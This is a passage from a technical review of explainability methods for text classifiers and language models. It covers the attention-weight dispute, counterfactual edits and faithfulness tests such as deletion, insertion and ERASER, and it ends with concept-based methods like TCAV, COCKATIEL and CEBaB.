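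Bodria and colleagues say they replaced words with spaces for both LIME and integrated gradients. This may be loose wording, as the spaces may have served as the baseline in an otherwise correct calculation. Still, it is unclear exactly what their results for integrated gradients on text measure. Sun and colleagues give a better reason for the difficulty of scoring words: language consists of separate tokens, while pixel values vary continuously.

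### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights determine how much information the model takes from each token when it processes another. They seem to avoid the problem of missing words, because the model already calculates them without any words being deleted. The survey advises against using them as explanations, based on Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). According to Bodria and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could produce equivalent outputs.

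Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for individual inputs without changing the rest of the model, but a model learns the two together. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to give similar outputs with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the new weights were less useful than the original ones when built into a simpler network, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the task. They also proposed checking whether a model does just as well when every token gets equal attention, in which case its attention weights cannot explain much.

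The missing correlation with gradients is weak evidence, because the gradients could be at fault. The alternative weights are a better argument, because they show that nobody can tell from attention weights alone whether a highly weighted token was decisive. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that this does not make the weights meaningless, which is a more modest claim than saying they are faithful explanations. Kim and colleagues called the matter controversial in 2020. Luo, Ivison and colleagues wrote in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) that recent work had questioned the faithfulness of attention weights.

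Both sides worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues had already pointed out that a token can also influence the output through the network's memory, and attention weights do not show this influence. Newer language models make the weights even harder to interpret. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, or 5.76 million weights for a 200-token review. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "bad" can already contain information about "not", so a high weight on that position is not a weight on "bad" alone. The survey's advice is sensible for anyone who wants a finished explanation, but the survey covers only one side of the argument.

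### Counterfactual texts

A counterfactual avoids dividing credit between words, because it only has to show a change that would have led to a different output. SEDC, a method from 2014, looks for words whose removal changes the classification, trying single words first and then combinations. If the classifier in the "not bad" example calls a text positive when the probability is above 0.50, SEDC finds two answers, because removing "not" reduces the probability to 0.10 and removing "bad" reduces it to 0.35. SEDC therefore identifies "bad" as important, although the word's Shapley value is zero.

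But like LIME, SEDC can produce broken sentences, and it can only remove words. In a table, a counterfactual can raise an income from 15,000 to 40,000 and still describe a possible application. A message with three words missing is of little use to someone who wants to know why a filter blocked the original. Luo and colleagues left counterfactuals out of their survey because only a few early studies had examined them in language processing.

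Later methods generate readable alternatives. CAT uses a language model to replace words so that the result stays grammatical. Polyjuice leaves a blank in the sentence, and a language model fills it according to an instruction such as "negation", "insert" or "shuffle". From "The waiter was friendly", it might produce "The waiter was not friendly" or "The waiter was friendly but slow". A person can then run the classifier on each version to see which ones change its output. Bodria and colleagues consider this interactive approach promising, although it needs more human work than an automatic method.

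Current language models make such rewrites much easier to obtain. A developer can ask one to make a restaurant review positive with as few changes as possible, and the model can replace a waiter who rolled his eyes with one who smiled, which no method that deletes words can do. The developer then has to run the classifier on the new text to confirm that the edit changes its output, because a review the language model has rewritten as positive may still be classified as negative.

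The cause of the change is less certain. A fluent rewrite often alters the length, tone and choice of words along with the intended detail, and the classifier may have responded to any of these. There is also no guarantee that a language model's edit is the smallest possible. Even if twenty rewrites leave the output unchanged, a twenty-first might change it. To estimate the effect of a single concept, researchers therefore need rewrites that change that concept and as little else as possible.

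### Explaining text that a model writes

A sentiment classifier has one output to explain for each review. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, each with its own probability, so every token could have its own explanation. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. They attributed each output token to the English words and found that "und" came mostly from "and" and "morgen" mostly from "morning". The network was so nonlinear that the calculation needed 100 to 1,000 points on each path.

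Translation suits this kind of explanation because most output words have a counterpart in the input. But when a model answers a question, each token of the answer can depend on the whole prompt and on everything the model has written so far. A prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 300 tokens would give 104,850 scores, many of them for commas and articles.

One way to reduce the number is to explain the answer as a whole. The logarithm of its probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

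log P(answer | prompt) = Σ_t log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

With Shapley values and integrated gradients, the scores for a sum of outputs equal the sum of the scores for each output, provided the baseline stays the same. A developer can add up scores this way to explain a sentence or the whole answer. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that this holds approximately for LIME when there are enough altered copies of the text. But the total can hide what the reader wants to know. If someone asks why a model named a particular drug, the scores for the drug's name matter more than those for the polite sentence around it.

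Another way is to score larger parts of the input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a model's answer to sentences in documents the user supplied. The method removes sentences at random, measures how the probability of the original answer changes and fits a weighted sum, much as LIME does. Removing a sentence usually leaves the others grammatical, so sentences are closer to columns in this respect than words are. The explanation is also much shorter, but it cannot show which words in a sentence mattered. And if two sentences contain the same fact, removing only one may change nothing.

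Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry returned to attention weights in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025). Their method uses deletion experiments to learn how much to rely on each set of attention weights in a model, then uses the weights to estimate the effects of further deletions. It performed about as well as methods that need many deletions, with much less computation. This is a reasonable way to avoid the old dispute over whether attention weights are explanations by themselves, because the weights only have to predict what happens when someone removes part of the text, which researchers can check.

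All methods that score a fixed answer measure the probability of particular words, which can fall even when the model would have given the same answer in different words. Letting the model write a new answer after each deletion avoids this, but then someone has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Many companies also offer their models only through an interface that does not provide gradients, so outside users cannot use integrated gradients and are left with methods that query the model repeatedly.

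When a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, a word's score can also depend on whether those steps are held fixed. Suppose a model reads a contract, writes "the notice period is 30 days" and then concludes that a letter arrived too late. If the scoring method keeps that sentence but deletes the notice clause from the contract, the conclusion may hardly change, so the clause looks unimportant. If the model has to rewrite its steps without the clause, the conclusion may change. Both results can be correct, but only the second shows that the answer depended on the contract.

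## Testing whether the highlighted words mattered

The obvious way to check whether the highlighted words in a review mattered is to remove them and see whether the model's output changes. Most faithfulness tests for word scores are versions of this test, so they rely on deleting words, the same step that makes the scores hard to calculate.

### Two curves and two differences

The tests that Bodria and colleagues used come from work on images. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed scoring pixels by covering random parts of a picture, along with two ways to test such scores. The deletion test removes parts of the input one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the probability of the original class each time. The result is the area under the curve of these probabilities. If the parts that mattered go first, the probability drops early, so a small area is good.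 The insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the parts in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose a classifier reads "Dull plot, terrible acting", and an explanation ranks "terrible" first, followed by "dull", "plot" and "acting". The probabilities of "negative" in this table are invented.

| Words removed or added so far | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.50 |
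| "terrible" | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| "terrible", "dull" | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| "terrible", "dull", "plot" | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Area under the curve | 0.68 | 0.90 |

If the explanation had ranked the words in the opposite order, the areas would swap to 0.90 for deletion and 0.68 for insertion. A random ranking is equally likely to produce any order or its reverse, so its average area is the same in both tests. The more the insertion area exceeds the deletion area, the more informative the ranking is.

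DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made up of seven text datasets, used two related measures. If b is the probability of the class the model originally chose, x is the text and r is the set of highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = b(x) − b(x without r)

sufficiency = b(x) − b(r alone)

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the words sharply lowers the model's confidence in its prediction, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, meaning that the words alone are enough to support it. Highlighting only "terrible" in the example gives a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.04. The word is enough alone but barely needed, because "dull" expresses much the same opinion. Highlighting both adjectives gives a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and a sufficiency of −0.01.

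When a method scores every token, DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. Their film reviews have 774 tokens on average, so the top 1% is about eight tokens.

### The survey's results

Bodria and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 100 instances from each dataset. RISE scored 0.978 for insertion and 0.120 for deletion on handwritten digits from MNIST, and 0.50 and 0.044 on photographs from ImageNet. Grad-CAM did worse on ImageNet, scoring 0.21 for insertion and 0.139 for deletion.

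The text results cover film reviews from SST and IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activations with those for a baseline, and gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word vector. Each cell contains the results of the two tests.

| Method | SST | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.645 / 0.611 | 0.647 / 0.616 | 0.760 / 0.763 |
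| LIME | 0.620 / 0.634 | 0.648 / 0.599 | 0.771 / 0.751 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.630 / 0.614 | 0.600 / 0.645 | 0.757 / 0.752 |
| Gradient × input | 0.629 / 0.585 | 0.630 / 0.632 | 0.759 / 0.748 |

The journal version labels the first number in each cell deletion and the second insertion, while the preprint labels them the other way round. The preprint may well be right, because its labels put insertion ahead in eight of the twelve cells and the journal's do so in only four. But the two numbers differ by at most 0.049 in any cell and by 0.012 on average, so with either labelling the rankings did about as well as random ones would.

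The methods also hardly differ from one another. Assuming the samples are independent, no two methods in the same column and test are more than two standard errors apart. On ImageNet, RISE beats LIME on insertion by more than four standard errors. As in most of the ImageNet results, the standard deviations (0.15 to 0.33) are far larger than any difference between methods, but they describe how much individual reviews vary. An average over 100 reviews is about ten times more precise.

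The table therefore doesn't support the survey's preference for gradient methods over LIME on text. LIME has the best scores in both tests on SST with the journal's labels, and on IMDB with the preprint's labels.

### Poor explanations, redundant wording or a bad test

The contrast with images is partly due to how the survey ran the tests. For images, the deletion test painted removed pixels black, but the insertion test started with a blurred picture. A blurred picture still contains information, so even a random ranking would probably do better on insertion than on deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced this arrangement, write that blurring raises the insertion scores of all methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on explaining image models, adds that deletion favours sharply focused maps and insertion favours more diffuse ones. For text, insertion had no such advantage,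 because both tests used the same words and the same empty text.

The survey also measured accuracy instead of probability. In the invented example, removing both adjectives lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.96 to 0.55, but accuracy doesn't change because the classifier still chooses "negative". A small loss of evidence can easily change the prediction when there are a thousand classes, but when there are only two, the remaining words have to favour the wrong one. A two-class classifier that guesses is also right about half the time. For both reasons, it is hard for a sentiment model to get a very low deletion score, however good the explanation is.

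Bodria and colleagues also blame the test, because removing one word may either destroy a sentence's meaning or barely change it. Neither possibility explains the results very well, since the curves continue until every word has been removed.

Redundant wording is a more likely explanation. A long review may call a film dull in six different ways, so removing the three most important words barely changes the prediction. But redundancy should also raise insertion scores, because the first few words inserted would be enough for the right answer. Insertion scores of around 0.6 seem too low for that, unless the classifiers handled very short texts badly.

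DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with random scores, and their results are evidence against another possibility, that the explanations themselves are generally poor. On film reviews, LIME did better than random on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. It also did better on FEVER, where a model checks claims against source texts, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 against 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.014 against 0.122. LIME was barely better than random on comprehensiveness for medical trial reports, at 0.006 against −0.001, but the classifier itself did badly there. Word scores can therefore pick out words that affect the output, and the survey's test was probably too coarse to show it.

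### What a model does with fragments

The more serious objection to every test of this kind is that a model that learned from whole reviews has to judge a text with half its words missing. Its output may reflect how strange the text is as much as the loss of the words. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out that perturbation tests do not usually check for this.

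Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual version of this objection is too weak. That version says nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input was unfamiliar to the model. They reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the output to change.

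Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike anything in the data, the output depends heavily on things like the random numbers with which training started. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test how important a word is, someone replaces it with BERT's mask token, which marks a gap. The model now sees only a mask token, which it never saw during this training, so its answer can't come from the data. Yet every importance score depends on that answer. The same problem affects deletion and comprehensiveness, which could rank two methods differently if someone retrained the same model from another random start.

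Testing a model on fragments does show how it responds to them, but a reader of a highlighted review wants to know whether the highlighted words affected the model's prediction on the full review.

How much this matters depends partly on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, ten times each on two datasets. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five different methods, and treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were more familiar to the model. Using the mask token or making the model's attention skip the removed tokens worked best. Deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 percentage points more, and replacing them with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over plausible substitutes, the remedy that Kim and colleagues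 proposed for calculating scores, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. A language model can suggest a good substitute for one missing comma, but it has little context to use when most of a sentence is gone.

### Repairs

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to train models on fragments as well as full texts. They add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on fragments and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

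Training on fragments also changed the explanation scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues used a simple search that tried random sets of words and kept the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points for ordinary models but only 31.6 for models trained on fragments. Apparently a good part of the original score came from how ordinary models reacted to strange inputs.

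With about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Unlike the random ranking in ERASER, it checks each candidate against the score and keeps the best one. The only method that consistently beat it was a more systematic search that Hase and colleagues developed. They accept optimizing the score directly, provided the model has been trained on fragments. But if a method was built to maximize a score, a high score isn't independent evidence that the method works. A set of words can be enough to produce an output without being what the model relied on when it read the whole text.

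Training on fragments also requires control over the model, and it explains only the retrained model, so it can't tell someone why an existing filter blocked a message. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance and the model was trained for those changes. By that definition, most tests that delete words from a commercial language model's input can't show that an explanation is faithful. That seems too strict, but it does identify the weak point of these tests, which is that the models weren't trained on text with words deleted.

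Two other remedies each train a second model. ROAR removes the highest-scored parts of every example in the dataset, trains the second model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. It can compare explanation methods, but it can't judge the explanation of a single review. EVAL-X trains its second model on incomplete inputs and uses it for the evaluation. Hase and colleagues object that this model may not rely on the same words as the original.

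A simpler problem is that methods may remove different amounts of text. A method that highlights phrases will usually delete more words than one that highlights single tokens, and will affect the prediction more for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore removes the same number of distinct tokens for each method and adds a random baseline that removes just as many. It also counts only changed predictions, which makes the results easy to read but ignores smaller shifts in probability. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies a similar principle to tests that keep each token with a probability based on its score. It compares methods only at the same overall probability of keeping text, so that a method can't do better by giving every token a high score.

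Another option is to avoid the test by building a model in two stages, where the first selects a passage and the second receives only that passage. DeYoung and colleagues consider such explanations faithful by construction. On FEVER, the two-stage model scored 0.877, compared with 0.870 for a model given the full text, but on film reviews it scored 0.860, compared with 0.970. The first stage can still cause problems, because it may in effect make the prediction and then select a passage to match.

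### Passages marked by people

ERASER also contains passages that people marked as evidence for the right answer. These passages are an attractive standard because a method's highlights can be compared with them without deleting any text. People also agree quite well on what to mark. On film reviews, agreement between annotators was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

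But as with the reading-comprehension passages in ExPMRC, agreement with annotators is evidence that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. If a sentiment model relied on the name of a director whose films usually get bad reviews, a faithful explanation would highlight the name, but few annotators would have marked it.

In practice, the two standards rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked in film reviews. Attention weights scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. On comprehensiveness, which measures the effect on the output, LIME scored 0.187 and attention weights 0.129. The second ranking is also uncertain because of the problems with fragments, but at least it depends on the model. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) gives the same warning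 about passages that people mark in medical reports.

### Inputs with a known answer

A test is most convincing when the researcher already knows what the model used. This is fairly easy to arrange with artificial tables. If the label depends only on columns two and five, and the model has learned this, an explanation should identify those columns. Researchers can do something similar with images, as Yeh and colleagues did using pictures with captions. Bodria and colleagues point out that such results don't carry over directly to real data, where nobody knows the right answer. These tests can still expose a method that fails even on easy cases.

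Random words would not make a review, and real sentences contain many accidental clues. The closest equivalent for text is a pair of sentences that differ in only a few chosen words. In the GECO dataset, part of *GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark for biases in explanations, the sentences differ only in words that signal gender, such as "him" and "her" or "sister" and "brother". A classifier that can tell the two versions apart must have used those words, because nothing else distinguishes them. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which compares how well explanation methods work on male and female inputs, describes this as equivalent, in a way, to knowing the right feature importance.

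GECO is an advance over marked passages, but it identifies the words a model used less completely than similar tests do for tables. If a sentence contains both "him" and "brother", the model may have used only one of them, and an explanation that highlighted just that word would be correct. The task is also unusually easy for methods that score individual words, because the classes differ only in individual words. A method could score perfectly on GECO and still give "bad" a score of zero in "not bad".

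*Gender Bias in Explainability* also turns COMPAS, a table used to predict whether offenders will reoffend, into text. Gender has a weaker influence there, and the texts don't come in matched pairs. This makes the test closer to real use, but it no longer has a built-in right answer.

### Tests on current language models

Newer work mostly applies the old tests to larger models. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as widely adopted. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses areas under curves like those from RISE. Its method traces influence through the text a model has already written, instead of considering each output token separately. On 500 examples from two datasets, with eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, it beat the simpler approach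 in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and 30% at most. This shows only that the new scores predict how the models respond to altered prompts better than the old ones do.

Other evaluations are less thorough. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four tests, including deletion, to six models but only seven prompts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests several modern models by replacing the vectors of important tokens with zeros. This was one of the weaker ways of removing words in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Zeroing may disrupt larger models less than it disrupted BERT, but that would need checking.

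Language models also bring a new problem because they can fill gaps from memory. If a prompt contains a biography of a well-known physicist and someone deletes the sentence about her birthplace, the model may name the right town anyway. The sentence then appears not to matter, although the model may have used it when it was there. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) mentions such memory as a reason that removing sentences has limited effects on generated biographies. Its main measure checks whether the newly generated text still implies the original sentence, which avoids penalizing a model for choosing different words. The paper also defines comprehensiveness so that lower values are better, the reverse of ERASER's definition.

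*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changes internal features of the model rather than the text. In the simpler of two settings, importance scores from SHAP and integrated gradients across 116 features had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect. The correlation with the direction of the effect was −0.054, so the scores gave some idea of how much a feature mattered but almost none of whether it pushed the output up or down. Changing internal features avoids broken sentences, but it can put a model into internal states that no ordinary text would produce.

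## Measuring concepts inside a trained text model

If no single word in a review expresses rude service, a word score can't represent it, but the model may still have detected it. A neural network turns each input into activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Reviews that describe rude service may have similar activations even if they share no words. Several methods search activations for concepts. Most were first developed for images and have been harder to use on text, mainly because a text rarely contains only one concept.

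### A direction for each concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), for images. To test whether stripes matter when a model recognises zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The software records the network's activations for both sets at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept's direction, v, is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

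The software then takes each zebra picture x and calculates how fast the score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations, h for the part of the network that turns them into the class score, and ∇h for its gradient. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four inputs in the class.

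| Gradient | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | No |
| (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | Yes |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 | No |

Two of the four products are positive, so the score is 0.5. The size of the products doesn't matter, so if the second gradient were (0.5, −0.3), its product would be 0.06 and the score would rise to 0.75, although the model would have hardly changed. Kim and colleagues note that the score could take size into account.

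Even a random set of examples produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected the dots concept for zebras despite its high score. For text, the test could also reject concepts that matter. Negation makes "bad" better and "good" worse, so its score could be near 0.5 even if a sentiment model relied on it heavily.

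TCAV lets the user choose concepts after the model has been trained, and sometimes needs few examples. With 30 pictures per concept, it showed that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested when a network recognised dumbbells. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV found that aneurysms counted towards the mildest grade, although they indicate a more severe one. The model often rated mild cases too high, and the doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell it to give aneurysms less weight.

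The experiment with captioned cabs and cucumbers also comes from this paper. Kim and colleagues describe showing the fifty participants only saliency maps. The evidence for TCAV is that its scores closely followed how well the models did on pictures without captions. This shows that TCAV found the right concept, but not that people understand its scores better than saliency maps. The contrast in the later account by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar is therefore weaker than it looks.

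### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that the user has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, a method that looks for concepts automatically. It cuts the pictures of a class into segments, runs each segment through a network and groups those with similar activations. It then discards segments that don't fit their group and calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group. For example, pieces of asphalt form a group because almost every picture of a police van contains some, but grass that appears in only one picture doesn't form a group.

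*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, samples 50 pictures per class by default and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten groups. A person still has to decide what each group shows, which is usually quick with pictures. According to the ACE paper, the results depend on how well the segmentation and grouping work, and above all on whether the network's measure of similarity matches human judgment.

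Text has no ready equivalent of the first step. Image segments follow changes in colour and texture, so they often end where an object or surface ends, and a piece of asphalt still looks like asphalt on its own. An opinion in a review may take up two words or three paragraphs. In "The soup was cold. So was the waiter", readers need the first sentence to understand the second as a comment on service, and they also have to notice that "cold" has changed its meaning. Splitting the text at full stops would separate the second sentence from the context it needs, but keeping both sentences together would mix food and service in one segment.

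Methods for text have to choose a unit of text to work with. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* divides methods for discovering concepts into two families, one based on grouping and the other on splitting up a table of activations. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapted the second approach from images to text.

### Concepts from excerpts

COCKATIEL starts with texts that the model has put in one class and takes excerpts from them. These can be whole texts, sentences of at least six words or clauses. Jourdan and colleagues reject single words and pairs of words as too unfocused to explain anything. The excerpts' activations at the model's last layer form a table A, with one row per excerpt. The method then looks for two smaller tables that approximately reproduce it:

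A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept an excerpt contains. If the concepts were (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), an excerpt with activations (2, 1, 5) would contain two units of the first and one of the second. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to one another. Without this rule, large concepts could cancel each other out within an excerpt, which would make the result harder to interpret.

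COCKATIEL ranks concepts by changing their amounts at random and measuring how much the model's output varies. A concept's importance is the share of this variation that would remain if all the other amounts were fixed, averaged over their possible values. This accounts for larger changes and the combined effects of concepts, whereas TCAV considers only a tiny step in one direction. To show users what a concept represents, COCKATIEL removes each word or clause in turn, measures how much of the concept disappears, and highlights the text accordingly. This step brings back the problem of deleting words, but only for interpreting the concepts, not ranking them.

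Jourdan and colleagues tested COCKATIEL on beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The model had been trained only to predict whether the overall rating was above three out of five. With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL matched the marked passages with an average F1 score of 47, compared with 40.9 for ConRAT, the best of the competing methods. F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted text that people had also marked, with recall, the share of marked text that the method found. ConRAT had the higher average precision in this setting, at 43.8 against 40.6, although Jourdan and colleagues write that their method was better on all three measures.

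The result also depends on how Jourdan and colleagues matched concepts to aspects. For each aspect, they used all the annotated reviews to find the concept with the highest F1 score, and reported that score. This shows that one of the 20 concepts resembled "aroma", but a user without the annotations would still have to find it. The test also doesn't show that the model used aroma, and Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores importance. They checked importance separately on film reviews, where removing concepts in order of importance affected the output more than removing them in random order, so the ranking was at least informative.

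The concepts from film reviews are weaker explanations. Jourdan and colleagues named the three most important ones for negative reviews "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring/stupid movie". They chose the names by hand after reading the highlighted text, and they admit that someone else might choose differently. More importantly, telling a person that a review contained the concept "the worst movie" explains little about why the model classified it as negative. The concepts resemble the prediction, perhaps because the method takes its excerpts from a single predicted class and its activations from the last layer, where the model has nearly finished computing its prediction.

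### How much a set of concepts covers

Even if ten concepts each influence a model, most of its behaviour may depend on something else. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score to measure this. They reduce each input to its concept scores, train a small network to rebuild the activations from those scores, and pass the result through the rest of the model. If the accuracy is then a_c, the original model's accuracy is a, and guessing would achieve a_r, then

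completeness = (a_c − a_r) / (a − a_r)

A score of 1 means the concepts are enough for the model's usual accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. Concepts that are useless on their own can be sufficient together. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of three concepts is present, and each is independently present half the time. Knowing two of the three doesn't help predict the answer, so their completeness is 0, and adding the third raises it to 1. ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, uses Shapley values to divide the completeness among the concepts. In this example, each concept would get a third of the total.

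Yeh and colleagues tested their method on IMDB film reviews, using every run of ten consecutive words as a possible excerpt. Many excerpts break off mid-thought, such as "poorly constructed what comes across as interesting is the". Still, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. This corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, compared with 90% for the model and 50% for guessing.

| Concept | Frequent words in its excerpts | ConceptSHAP |
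|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, ever, awful, waste | 0.280 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 |
| 3 | like, love, good, character | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 |

The four values add up to 0.90, but under the method's rules they should add up to 0.97. The concepts did correspond to something the model responded to. Adding five excerpts of the first concept to the end of each test review lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while excerpts of the fourth concept raised it to 0.678.

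But two of these concepts are mostly negative opinion and the other two mostly positive opinion. Their completeness score is high because they nearly restate the label, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. In animal photographs, the same method found concepts such as grass and head shape, which don't restate the animal's name. Yeh and colleagues' user study, in which people correctly identified all five hidden concepts, also used images of simple shapes. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) continues the research on completeness.

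Another limitation is that the score measures whether the concepts lead to the correct labels, not whether they reproduce the model's own answers, including its mistakes. The small network that rebuilds the activations could therefore use the concepts in a way the original model does not. Concept bottleneck models avoid this problem because they score named concepts first and predict from those scores alone.

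### Concepts that come together

Many useful text concepts overlap with the label to some degree. Film reviews are an extreme case, because almost everything in them is an opinion about the film. In a restaurant review, "good food" is a reason for the positive label and also part of what makes the review positive. A user can collect images of stripes without zebras, because stripes also occur on shirts and tents, but it is much harder to collect praise for food that contains no positive opinion.

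Concepts also tend to occur together. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if the food was good and 0.1 if it was bad, and ignores everything else. If food and service are both good or both bad in 80% of reviews, the average probability is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

for reviews with good service and 0.26 for reviews with bad service. Service seems to make a difference of 0.48, although it has no effect. Statisticians call this confounding.

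TCAV can make the same mistake. Suppose the first activation in the earlier example represents the quality of the food and the second represents, more weakly, the quality of the service. The model uses only the food activation, so the gradient is (1, 0) for every review. A linear classifier trained to recognise good service would use the food activation too, because good food strongly predicts good service. Its direction might then be (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the gradient and this direction is 0.6 for every review, which gives the highest possible TCAV score, 1, for a concept the model does not use. Repeating the training with other random reviews would probably not reveal the error, because the examples of good service stay the same.

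The examples can also bring in other properties. Kim and colleagues used pictures of chief executives to define the concept "CEO", then sorted pictures of stripes by how closely they matched it. Pinstripes came first, possibly because of the executives' suits and ties. They suggest sorting as a way to find such biases. In text, complaints about rude service might be longer and angrier than other reviews and come mostly from restaurants with waiters. A classifier could separate them by length, anger or the mention of a waiter, and the user would still call its direction "rude service". A reader can spot pinstripes in pictures within seconds, but has to read many complaints to notice that they are all long and angry.

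A better comparison set helps. Kim and colleagues also train directions that separate two related concepts, such as striped and dotted textures. For reviews, one could compare rude with friendly service in texts of similar length about similar restaurants. This removes the differences the user has thought of, but somebody has to write or find well-matched examples.

### Changing one concept at a time

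The causal alternative is to change one concept in a text, keep everything else the same and measure the change in output. For a single review, the effect of changing a concept from c to c′ is

effect = b(review with c′) − b(review with c)

and the average over many reviews is the causal concept effect. In the example with food and service, the effect of service would correctly be zero, because rewriting the waiter would leave the food as it was. The difficulty is that the second review doesn't normally exist.

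For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change what a review said about one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) or to remove any opinion about it. In a simplified example, the original review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has four stars. Making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, and making the waiter friendly raises it to five. The dataset contains 15,089 texts in all. Five people labelled each text for every aspect, and five rated it overall. The majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's intended label in 99% of cases.

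These pairs let researchers compare a model's responses with people's. The table shows the average change in star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

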